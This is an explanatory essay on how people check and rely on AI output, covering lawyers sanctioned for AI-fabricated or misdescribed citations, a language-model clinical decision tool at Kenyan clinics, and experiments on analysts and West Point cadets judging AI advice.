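The paradox is more convincing when checking means doing the whole job again. If a lawyer asks a model to summarise 1,000 contracts and then has to read all 1,000 to confirm the summaries, the model has saved only the work of writing them. Even here, people and AI can divide the work in other ways. *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xi and colleagues in which systems that combined people and AI shortened contract review and improved error detection. This is evidence against a general claim that AI's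 value is negligible.

Another reply to Yuvaraj is that software can do some of the checking. Thomson Reuters calls manual verification of every AI-generated citation "unrealistic at scale", and describes programs that check citations against legal databases and flag cases that don't exist, misquoted passages and misstated rulings. Thomson Reuters sells legal software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it for invented cases. If a program cuts the cost of looking up 30 citations from $400 to $20, checking is worth the money in every row of the earlier table.

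Programs leave more work to the lawyer when checking whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it. Filevine, another vendor, ran its software on federal filings from cases in which judges had identified possible AI errors. The software verified 61.8% of 2,073 citations and flagged the other 38.2%, about 790, for a lawyer to review, with 8.4% classed as severe. Ordinary briefs should produce fewer flags than these filings. A lawyer would also need to know how many of the flags were wrong and how many errors the software missed.

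Many of the major legal research providers already offer tools that check whether a case exists. The effort of checking therefore can't fully explain why lawyers still cite invented cases in their filings.

### What lawyers and judges say about checking

Lawyers can avoid some verification by not using AI for work that would need a lot of it. Han and colleagues interviewed 18 non-litigation lawyers, who handle matters such as business deals, compliance and contracts. Their work includes verifying facts, such as checking that the owners named in one agreement match the shareholders listed in another document. They used generative AI for drafting and polishing language, which they saw as low-risk, but concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and liability limited their use of it for verifying facts.

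Narrowing a tool's use in this way can be a calibrated response, but the interviews can't show whether it was. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and deliberately included some who had never used generative AI, so some of the answers reflected expectations rather than experience. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, they asked lawyers about their habits but didn't check AI drafts against the facts.

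Drafting is not always low-risk either. The lawyer in the Delaware case was using AI to help draft and condense arguments when false statements of law got into the brief. A model that shortens a paragraph about a court decision may also misstate what the court decided.

For its report on courts, Thomson Reuters interviewed nine judges and judicial officers, two state bar attorneys and six legal or technology specialists in the US and Canada in November and December 2025. The judges said AI had not changed a lawyer's duty to check. Judge Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, said the "same diligence" still applied. Another federal judge treats AI as a junior research assistant and confirms anything it suggests in an authoritative database or the case record before using it in an order.

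The duty to supervise may be the same for AI as for a human assistant, but the same habits give less protection. A human assistant who misreads a case will rarely invent one, so a supervisor who read drafts without looking up the citations could go for years without trouble. With a language model, that supervisor will eventually submit a filing that cites a nonexistent case. The Thomson Reuters report argues that lawyers in hallucination cases would probably have been careless with any tool. Some would have been, but with other tools their carelessness might never have led them to cite an invented case.

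### How checks fail between people

Several lawyers often work on the same filing, and each can assume that someone else has checked it. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) describes who did what before two defective filings were submitted. Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse* adds details from the lawyers' explanations.

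| Lawyer | Part in the defective filings |
|---|---|
| Main author, with over 30 years of patent experience | Used AI and was primarily responsible for the drafts |
| Senior colleague | Never looked at them before they were filed |
| Colleague on holiday abroad | Worked on a different filing and understood that the main author was in charge |
| Junior associate | Wrote other sections and made minor edits, with no instruction to review the law |
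| Local counsel | Received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but did not check the citations |

The firm banned AI for court filings, and the main author's colleagues said they didn't know it had been used. They trusted an experienced lawyer, so warnings about AI would have seemed irrelevant to them. The local counsel, a lawyer based where the court sits who files for an out-of-town firm, had caught a citation error in one of the team's earlier submissions. This time, none of the quotations or citations "drew [his] attention", so he didn't check any.

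Adding a reviewer can mean that fewer false citations are caught. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 70% of them. Two who work independently and just as carefully would catch 91% between them. But if each relies on the other and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%, fewer than the one careful reviewer. In the Kansas case nobody checked, so the number of lawyers made no difference.

A check can also fail when a senior lawyer delegates it. In January 2026, lawyers in a Delaware fee dispute filed a brief with invented quotations and false statements of law, which their opponents pointed out five days later. The lawyer who signed the brief admitted that nobody had verified the citations before filing and blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review, according to the court's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026). Lori Will, the Court of Chancery judge who wrote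 the order, replied that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is nondelegable, so a lawyer cannot meet it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

This lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool in question, according to Brinsa. He had given the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself or rechecking the citations after their review. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Will accepted these safeguards as a reason not to sanction the firm, but fined the lawyer $2,500. She did not order more training because he had already taken several courses and was teaching colleagues. He was the most thoroughly trained person involved and still skipped the check, though one case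 can't show that training is useless.

A check also covers only the version that someone checked. *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a lawyer's article in Advocate Magazine, describes a false claim that the Supreme Court had agreed to review an important case. The lawyer found and corrected it, but the AI model kept reintroducing it in later sessions. If a model shortens a brief after a colleague has checked the citations, someone has to check them again.

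Courts have responded by putting responsibility on everyone who signs or supervises. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a federal court in California said that a supervising lawyer should, at minimum, read and understand all pleadings and check the citations. This removes the excuse that someone else was in charge. But it also makes several people responsible for the same check, and each still has an incentive to skip it if they think the others have done it. Requiring a named person to record that they opened each case would leave less room for that assumption than a general duty shared by the whole team.

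Penalties vary for people in supporting roles. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Leniency toward someone who had no time to check a draft seems fair, but it also weakens the incentive to refuse drafts that arrive too late. Junior staff may fare worse. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer admitted wrongly relying on a draft and fired the firm's junior attorney.

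### Real cases with false descriptions

The corrected brief in the Delaware fee dispute shows why confirming that a case exists is not enough. The day after the opponents complained, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the false accounts of the law. He then insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported the argument.

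One of them was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002, which the brief cited for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. As Will pointed out, that idea appears nowhere in the decision, which concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit. A database search for the case name would have found the decision without revealing the problem. A search for the quoted words would have exposed an invented quotation, but the quotation marks had been removed, so readers could not tell that there was a quotation to check.

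Courts are seeing more of this kind of error. In February, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (cited in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Alimardani's law students also made this mistake more often than they invented sources.

Checking whether a case is described correctly costs much more than looking up its name, because someone has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In the example of 30 citations, if reading takes 15 minutes per case, checking them all takes 7.5 hours and costs $3,000, compared with $400 to look up the names. If each case has a 3% chance of being misdescribed, there is a 60% chance that the brief contains at least one misdescribed case. If the average loss when that happens is $5,000, the expected loss is about $3,000,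 so reading every case roughly breaks even.

These errors are also harder for anyone else to notice. If the chance of discovery falls from 20% to 10%, the lawyer's average loss drops to $2,500. Spending $3,000 to read the cases would then cost more than it saved, even if the lawyer knew the brief contained an error but not where. The client and the court still lose as much as before, so lawyers have the least incentive to check for the errors that are hardest to see. Checking costs much less for a lawyer who read the cases during the research, because comparing a familiar decision with one sentence takes a minute or two.

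Opponents have a strong motive to look for false citations, but they don't reliably report them all. In the Pennsylvania case, the judge noticed false citations in a motion and waited to see how the other side would respond, and the other side flagged one invented quotation.

The fall in Charlotin's figures could therefore mean that AI is making fewer errors of every kind, or that it is inventing fewer cases while still misdescribing real ones, which courts are less likely to notice. To find out which, researchers would have to read the decisions cited in a random sample of filings, including filings no one had complained about.

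## Underreliance at a clinic network in Kenya

A lawyer who relies too much on AI may be named in a judge's order, but a clinician who ignores its good advice seldom finds out. Most patients recover anyway, and nobody compares the treatment with the one the software suggested. Researchers did make that comparison at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Four studies of one tool there, AI Consult, found that clinicians both ignored good advice and followed bad advice with real patients.

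Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most of Penda's patients. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult sends their notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns comments on the tests, diagnosis or treatment. In 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get them. A second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes automatically and interrupts when it detects a serious problem.

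### Advice on request

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examines the first version. Clinicians used it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%) between February and the start of October 2024. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over that period.

The researchers also interviewed staff about when they used the tool. Clinicians first judged whether a case needed it, and they might not use it if the case looked familiar. Eighteen interviewees relied on the tool for many kinds of task, six used it only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision.

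Saving the tool for hard cases makes sense if clinicians can tell which cases are hard. In the Spanish simulation, an AI assistant seemed to help most with hard cases and do some harm in easy ones. But a case can look easy because the clinician has missed something. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought he had a cold. The newer version of AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate, so Njeri listened to his heart and heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. The older version required clinicians to press a button, which Njeri would have had little reason to do.

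Obong'o and colleagues conclude that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool that responds only when asked. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't know which unassisted visits contained errors. Clinicians also had other reasons to avoid the tool. Poor internet connections delayed its responses, and it sometimes recommended medicines that were unavailable in Kenya or treatment that differed from the national protocol. Four interviewees said it had misidentified medicines, for example by classing a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

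The clinicians who used the tool seemed to like it. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But the ratings don't show whether the clinicians acted on the advice.

### Good advice that changed nothing

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined what clinicians did with the advice in a random sample of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In each visit, the clinician had asked for the tool's most detailed response. Kenyan physicians compared the clinician's note before the advice, the advice and the final note.

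The physicians judged that 99% of the tool's responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines. Clinicians still left 62% of the notes (917) unchanged, but many of these needed no change, since 63% of all the initial notes raised no safety concern. A better measure of underreliance is the 362 visits, a quarter of the sample, in which clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool.

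The tool also gave bad advice, and some of it matched the final notes:

| | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician amended the note after the advice | 552 | 38% of all visits |
| Amendment fully removed an existing risk | 67 | 12.1% of amended notes |
| Amendment partly removed an existing risk | 51 | 9.2% of amended notes |
| Advice included a harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% of all visits |
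| Final note fully reflected the harmful recommendation | 25 | 22% of harmful recommendations |
| Final note partly reflected it | 42 | 37% of harmful recommendations |

The paper's abstract misreports the benefits. It gives 118 visits in which the advice "fully mitigated" a risk and puts them at 12.1% of amended notes. According to the full text, 118 is the total for full and partial mitigation, which is 21% of amended notes, and the 12.1% refers only to the 67 visits with full mitigation. (By coincidence, 67 is also the number of harmful recommendations that appeared in final notes.)

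Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, and suggest that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. The same pattern could appear if clinicians never read the advice. Suppose 100 notes each contain a mistake, and the tool points out 90 of the mistakes and endorses the other 10. If the clinician ignores every response, all 100 mistakes remain, and a reviewer comparing the advice with the final notes would conclude that the clinician had followed all of the harmful advice and none of the beneficial advice.

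Something like this seems to have happened at Penda. The reviewers classed 37 of the harmful recommendations as major safety concerns. The researchers audited these and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's note. Schemmer and colleagues would discard such cases because the advice matched the clinician's first answer.

The tool may not be the cause when a clinician adds something harmful after the tool suggests it, because the clinician may have already decided on it but not yet typed it. The study also had no comparison group of clinicians working without the tool. Some of the 67 cases probably were overreliance, and the researchers describe one clinician who followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. But 67 is an upper estimate of how often bad advice misled a clinician in this sample. Follow-up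 reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

The figure of 362 is also uncertain, because a clinician may have acted on advice without recording it. Still, helpful advice that changed nothing was more than five times as common as harmful advice that reached the final note. The ratio may differ for other uses of the tool, because the sample covered only the most detailed type of response, which clinicians chose for 15% of their requests. At least one clinician preferred that type for complex cases.

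The number of harmful recommendations also depends on who does the rating. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit in which Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe responses. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a sample of that size would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, although the tool may also have behaved differently in the two periods.

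### Traffic lights and shadow mode

The second version of AI Consult checks the notes each time a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on. A green check mark means it found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert signals a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

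From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in shadow mode, checking their notes and logging its responses without displaying them, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response in at least one category was red. When a clinician fixes the problem, the tool checks again and usually returns yellow or green. A high rate can mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed.

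| | Start of the rollout | End of the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| First response red, with the tool | 45% | 35% |
| First response red, shadow mode | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, with the tool | 35–40% | 20% |
| Left in red, shadow mode | 35–40% | 40% |

The alerts had very little effect in the first month. About 45% of visits with the tool started red and 35–40% ended red, but the figures were much the same in shadow mode, when the alerts were hidden. Presumably, some problems disappeared as clinicians completed their notes. Without the shadow mode comparison, Penda could have thought that clinicians were resolving some of the alerts.

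Penda found several reasons for this and addressed them in turn. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that responses were slow because so many requests were reaching the model at once, so engineers rebuilt the software to bring the average response time under three seconds. From March, colleagues and managers coached clinicians in using the tool. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers, and many were surprised by their ranking. The rate then fell to 20% with the tool, while the shadow group's stayed at about 40%. The study can't separate the effects of the coaching, the peer comparison and the faster software.

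The tool seemed to help more once clinicians responded to it. Independent physicians rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but these differences could have been due to chance. From March, the reductions were 16% and 13%, and neither was likely to be due to chance.

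The share of visits whose first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues think clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned what kind of note the software accepts. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 rated the visits and 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could arise because a language model had also assessed the clinicians' notes as they wrote them.

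At the 10th percentile (clinicians with some of the lowest rates), the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile (those with some of the highest), it fell at first but rose again towards the end of the rollout. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged, but some of them may have had good reasons to reject the alerts. The rate alone can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

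Patients may have died because clinicians did not act on the tool's alerts. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, seven of them in the group with the tool. In three of those seven, the tool had produced guidance that would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. One of the three patients was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died after several red alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw these alerts, because red alerts were not reliably visible at that stage.

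Three reports from the shadow group concerned patients whom hidden alerts might have helped, including a young adult with chest pain who died. Penda's reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. This is only weak evidence that it never did, since staff can report only the problems they notice.

OpenAI funded the study, employs several of the researchers, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Because OpenAI sells the model, it benefits from a finding that clinicians should have relied on the model more, although the random assignment and the blinding of the raters limit how far this interest could have influenced the results.

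### Why clinicians ignored the alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many that don't matter. If 45% of visits produce a red response, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day will get a pop-up in nine of those visits. If most of these pop-ups concern trivial gaps in the notes, the clinician may start closing them without reading them.

Early versions of the second tool caused this kind of fatigue. Red alerts appeared when a note lacked details that Penda's clinicians didn't usually record. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that some appeared because a note lacked a child's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely measure. During testing, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another by starting a check of a note that the clinician was still writing. Penda corrected these faults, partly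 by giving the model examples of problems that did and didn't deserve a red alert. However, raising the threshold for alerts means the tool will miss some real problems.

Advice can also come too late. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Some clinicians typed their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so even a correct alert was of little use. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

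Responding to alerts also takes time. During the rollout, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and most of the extra time came in visits with many checks. A clinician with a full waiting room may decide that a minor improvement isn't worth the delay.

Overconfidence is harder to establish as a cause. It could explain why clinicians didn't ask for advice in 2024 and why they dismissed alerts in 2025. Studies outside Penda offer some support. In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, the model alone far outscored doctors who had access to it. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a test of a Google system in which less extensively trained clinicians did better with AI assistance than primary care physicians, largely because the physicians were more confident in their own plans without being more accurate. But none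 of the Penda studies compared clinicians' confidence with their accuracy, so nobody knows how much of the underreliance there came from overconfidence.

Clinicians may also have ignored good advice because bad advice had made them distrust the tool, as in the betting game. Staff at Penda said they lost confidence in the first version when its suggestions didn't fit local practice. One user of the second version complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

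### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether the second version of the tool improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool but had no role in the research.

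The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm from a medical error. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher).

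The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect when most patients get better anyway. It also began four days after the rollout study ended. If some previous users of the tool were randomly assigned to the control group, they may have kept applying what they had learned from it, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

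The trial's more useful evidence on reliance comes from a panel of Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts. A red alert means that the model disagrees with what the clinician has written, so these cases avoid the problem of advice that matches the clinician's first answer. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%).

| Panel's rating of the advice | Clinician followed it fully | Followed it partly | Did not follow it | Total |
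|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they followed 21% of the unsafe advice in full, about the same as the 20% for safe advice.

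The panel also judged whether each clinician had been right to follow the advice as far as they did, and found 716 of the 1,000 decisions (71.6%) unjustified. This total doesn't distinguish good advice that clinicians ignored from bad advice that they followed. A flow chart published by Agweyu and colleagues gives the breakdown:

| What the clinician did | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
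| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

Clinicians followed the advice in full in only 15 of the 716 unjustified decisions and rejected it in 214. The other 487 are harder to classify, because a clinician who follows part of an alert may have left out something important or accepted something harmful. Of the 1,000 pieces of advice, 82 were neutral or unsafe. Even if the decisions on all 82 were unjustified, the other 634 unjustified decisions (89%) involved advice that the panel considered safe and appropriate. Most of these were probably underreliance.

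The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. It worked from written records, which might not mention that a patient had refused a test or couldn't afford it. An alert can also contain several suggestions, and a clinician who acts on the urgent one and skips the rest has only partly followed the alert.

Clinicians handled many alerts badly, yet their patients did about as well as those in the other group. One possible explanation is that the tool would have helped more if clinicians had followed it. The trial, unlike the rollout, added no incentives to act on alerts. Another is that many of the suggestions, though sensible, made little difference to whether a patient recovered within two weeks. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations.

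### Compliance and calibration

Penda's left-in-red rate measures how often clinicians comply with the tool, but calibrated reliance also requires overruling it when it is wrong. A clinic that ranks staff by compliance may therefore reward people who follow mistaken alerts.

Suppose three clinicians each receive 100 red alerts, of which 92 are right and 8 are wrong. The first follows them all. The second rejects all 8 wrong alerts but also 4 of the right ones. The third ignores 40 alerts at random.

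| | Alerts left in red | Right alerts ignored | Wrong alerts followed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every alert | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Judges alerts well | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ignores 40 at random | 40 | 37 | 5 | 42 |

Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they leave in red puts the first ahead of the second, even though the second makes half as many mistakes. But it correctly puts the third last, by a wide margin. When a tool is usually right and people ignore many of its alerts, pressing them to comply will usually reduce mistakes. Penda was in roughly this position in February 2025. Before its staff began coaching, they had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. The closer clinicians get to leaving no alerts in red, the more likely further pressure is to make them give in to wrong ones.

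How far to push also depends on the kind of alert. Korom and colleagues grouped visits by the last colour the tool returned, including the hidden responses in shadow mode, and recorded how often physicians found a clinically meaningful error:

| Part of the visit | Error rate when left red | When left yellow | When left green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
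| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For treatment and diagnosis, errors were about twice as common in visits with red responses as in visits left green. For tests, the colour had no detectable relation to errors, though few visits ended red in that category. A clinician who took treatment alerts more seriously than test alerts would be responding sensibly to this evidence, but could still rank below a colleague who obeyed both.

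Physicians found a diagnostic error in fewer than half of the visits left red for diagnosis, which seems to conflict with the panel's view that 92% of red-alert advice was safe and appropriate. This may be partly because clinicians with the tool had already dealt with many of the valid alerts, so a higher share of the remaining ones were doubtful. The physicians also often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error. The two groups of reviewers also judged different things, since advice can be safe and appropriate without correcting a mistake. For example, suggesting an extra question about a patient's history may be reasonable even when the diagnosis is already right. Following such an alert does no harm, but it takes time that another patient may need.

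Clinicians can also clear an alert without improving care. The software reads only the notes, so adding a sentence to the record may turn a red response green even if the patient's treatment stays the same. A target based on the colour gives clinicians a reason to do this, especially when they are in a hurry.

The left-in-red rate also excludes errors the tool misses. Physicians found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of the visits that ended green for diagnosis, and a treatment error in a third of those that ended green for treatment. A clinician who treats a green check mark as proof that the plan is sound will overlook these errors but can still have a perfect left-in-red rate.

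## Analysts who rarely learn whether they were right

At Penda Health, physicians could read the clinicians' notes afterwards and judge whether the software's advice had been right. Many analysts work on questions that are harder to settle. A consultant who recommends a merger, or an intelligence analyst who estimates that a government is bluffing, may never find out whether a language model's contribution to that judgement was correct.

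To calibrate their reliance on a tool, users need either outcome feedback, which is information about how a judgement turned out, or an independent check, because they can count only the errors they find out about. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's record reliably affected how often people followed it only when they learned the right answers. A lawyer who lacks feedback can look up a case, but an analyst judging whether a government is bluffing has no database that records the answer.

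### How soon the answer comes

Security analysts get the fastest feedback of the three, but mainly on the alerts they escalate. They work in security operations centres, where software monitors an organisation's computers for signs of attack and analysts decide whether each alert is harmless. If an analyst escalates a false alarm, they will often hear within hours or days that nothing was wrong. But an analyst who dismisses a real attack may not find out until the intruder does visible damage, which could take months. So when a model wrongly labels an alert harmless and the analyst dismisses it, the analyst will usually have reason to think the model was right.

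*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in such centres. False alarms are the usual complaint in this job, but the interviewees became more concerned about attacks missed through overreliance as they handed more work to language models. The interviews recorded opinions about this risk and could not count missed attacks.

A consultant usually waits months or years to see the result of their advice, and that result is hard to interpret. If a client follows the advice and sales rise, they might have risen anyway, because nobody sees what would have happened if the client had chosen another option.

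An intelligence analyst may wait decades to learn whether an estimate was right, or may never learn because the truth stays secret. A warning can also change the outcome. If a government reinforces its border after a warning and no attack follows, the analyst can't tell whether the warning prevented an attack or was a false alarm. Even a clear outcome is weak evidence of whether a single estimate was sound, because an event with a 70% probability fails to happen 30% of the time. Twenty estimates still leave some doubt. If an analyst gives 20 separate events a 70% chance each, and 14 happen, the result matches the estimates exactly, but 14 or more would also happen about 6% of the time if each event had only a 50% chance.

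An experiment with consultants shows how much can go unnoticed without feedback. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on business problems, some of them with access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with access to it worked faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher in quality. On a problem the researchers chose because the model was likely to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

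GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors may well solve that problem, but the experiment is still a good early example of how unevenly a model can perform on tasks that seem equally suitable for it. The researchers could measure the harm because they had written a problem with a known answer. In ordinary consulting work, the client would have received a confident recommendation, and years might have passed before anyone suspected it was wrong.

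### When agreement looks like accuracy

Analysts who rarely learn how events turned out may judge a model by how often it agrees with them. This works only if the analyst and the model tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose an analyst and a model each classify 100 intercepted documents as genuine or forged. In one case, both are good at the task and their errors are unrelated. In the other, both rely on the same misleading description of genuine documents, so they often make the same mistakes.

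| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 90 | 60 |
| Model right | 90 | 60 |
| Analyst and model agree | 82 | 82 |
| Agree and are right | 81 | 51 |
| Agree and are wrong | 1 | 31 |

The analyst sees only the third row, which is the same in both cases. A judgement on which the analyst and the model agree is almost certainly right if their errors are unrelated, but wrong nearly four times in ten if they share errors. An analyst who gains confidence each time the model agrees will end up equally confident in both cases.

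Learning the truth about a few documents would help a lot. Out of ten chosen at random, an analyst who is right 90% of the time would misjudge one on average, while an analyst who is right 60% of the time would misjudge four. The less accurate analyst has only about a 5% chance of getting nine or more right. But the outcomes that come to light in real work are rarely a random sample, because forgeries that fooled everyone are the least likely to be exposed.

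Analysts and language models may make the same errors because they often draw on the same reports. An analyst who reads a model's summary before forming a view will also agree with the summary more often, whether or not it is right.

### West Point cadets and the general public

Experiments can avoid unknown outcomes by using a task with a known answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did this with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

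Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They first did five practice rounds without an adviser and learned whether each answer was right. They then did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, but they decided at random whether the advice was right.

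Kahn and colleagues measured reliance on AI using the easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The paper calls the second row automation bias and the third row algorithm aversion. By these measures, cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public and about the same amount of algorithm aversion.

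The percentages are shares of all the rounds counted, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. When the researchers considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The true gap may be larger, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets' first answers were probably right more often, since they had scored 77% in practice and the public 52%.

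The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative because they seem to include many rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the two differed. But the 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of those, yet the table includes 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

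If so, the experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. It also doesn't show that cadets and the public were equally averse. Cadets probably got fewer first answers wrong, so good advice had fewer errors to correct, and the two groups could have behaved differently yet produced the same percentage. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

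The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better established, but its cause is unclear. Cadets study military decision-making and learn about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may have helped, but they had no untrained cadets for comparison. The public had taken part three years earlier, in 2022, and came from nine countries. Among other differences, 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. Once the researchers controlled for whether participants were cadets or members of the public, a score for knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. If training protected the cadets, their training in making decisions under pressure may have helped more than their lessons about AI.

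Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been tested. Across AI and human advisers, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The description didn't help participants in this experiment, because advisers described as well tested were no more accurate. At work, though, a tool's test results may be the best evidence available to someone who won't learn how their own cases turned out.

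### A curve across nine countries

The aircraft task came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The paper predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most because they would overestimate it, while complete beginners would distrust it and experts would know its limits.

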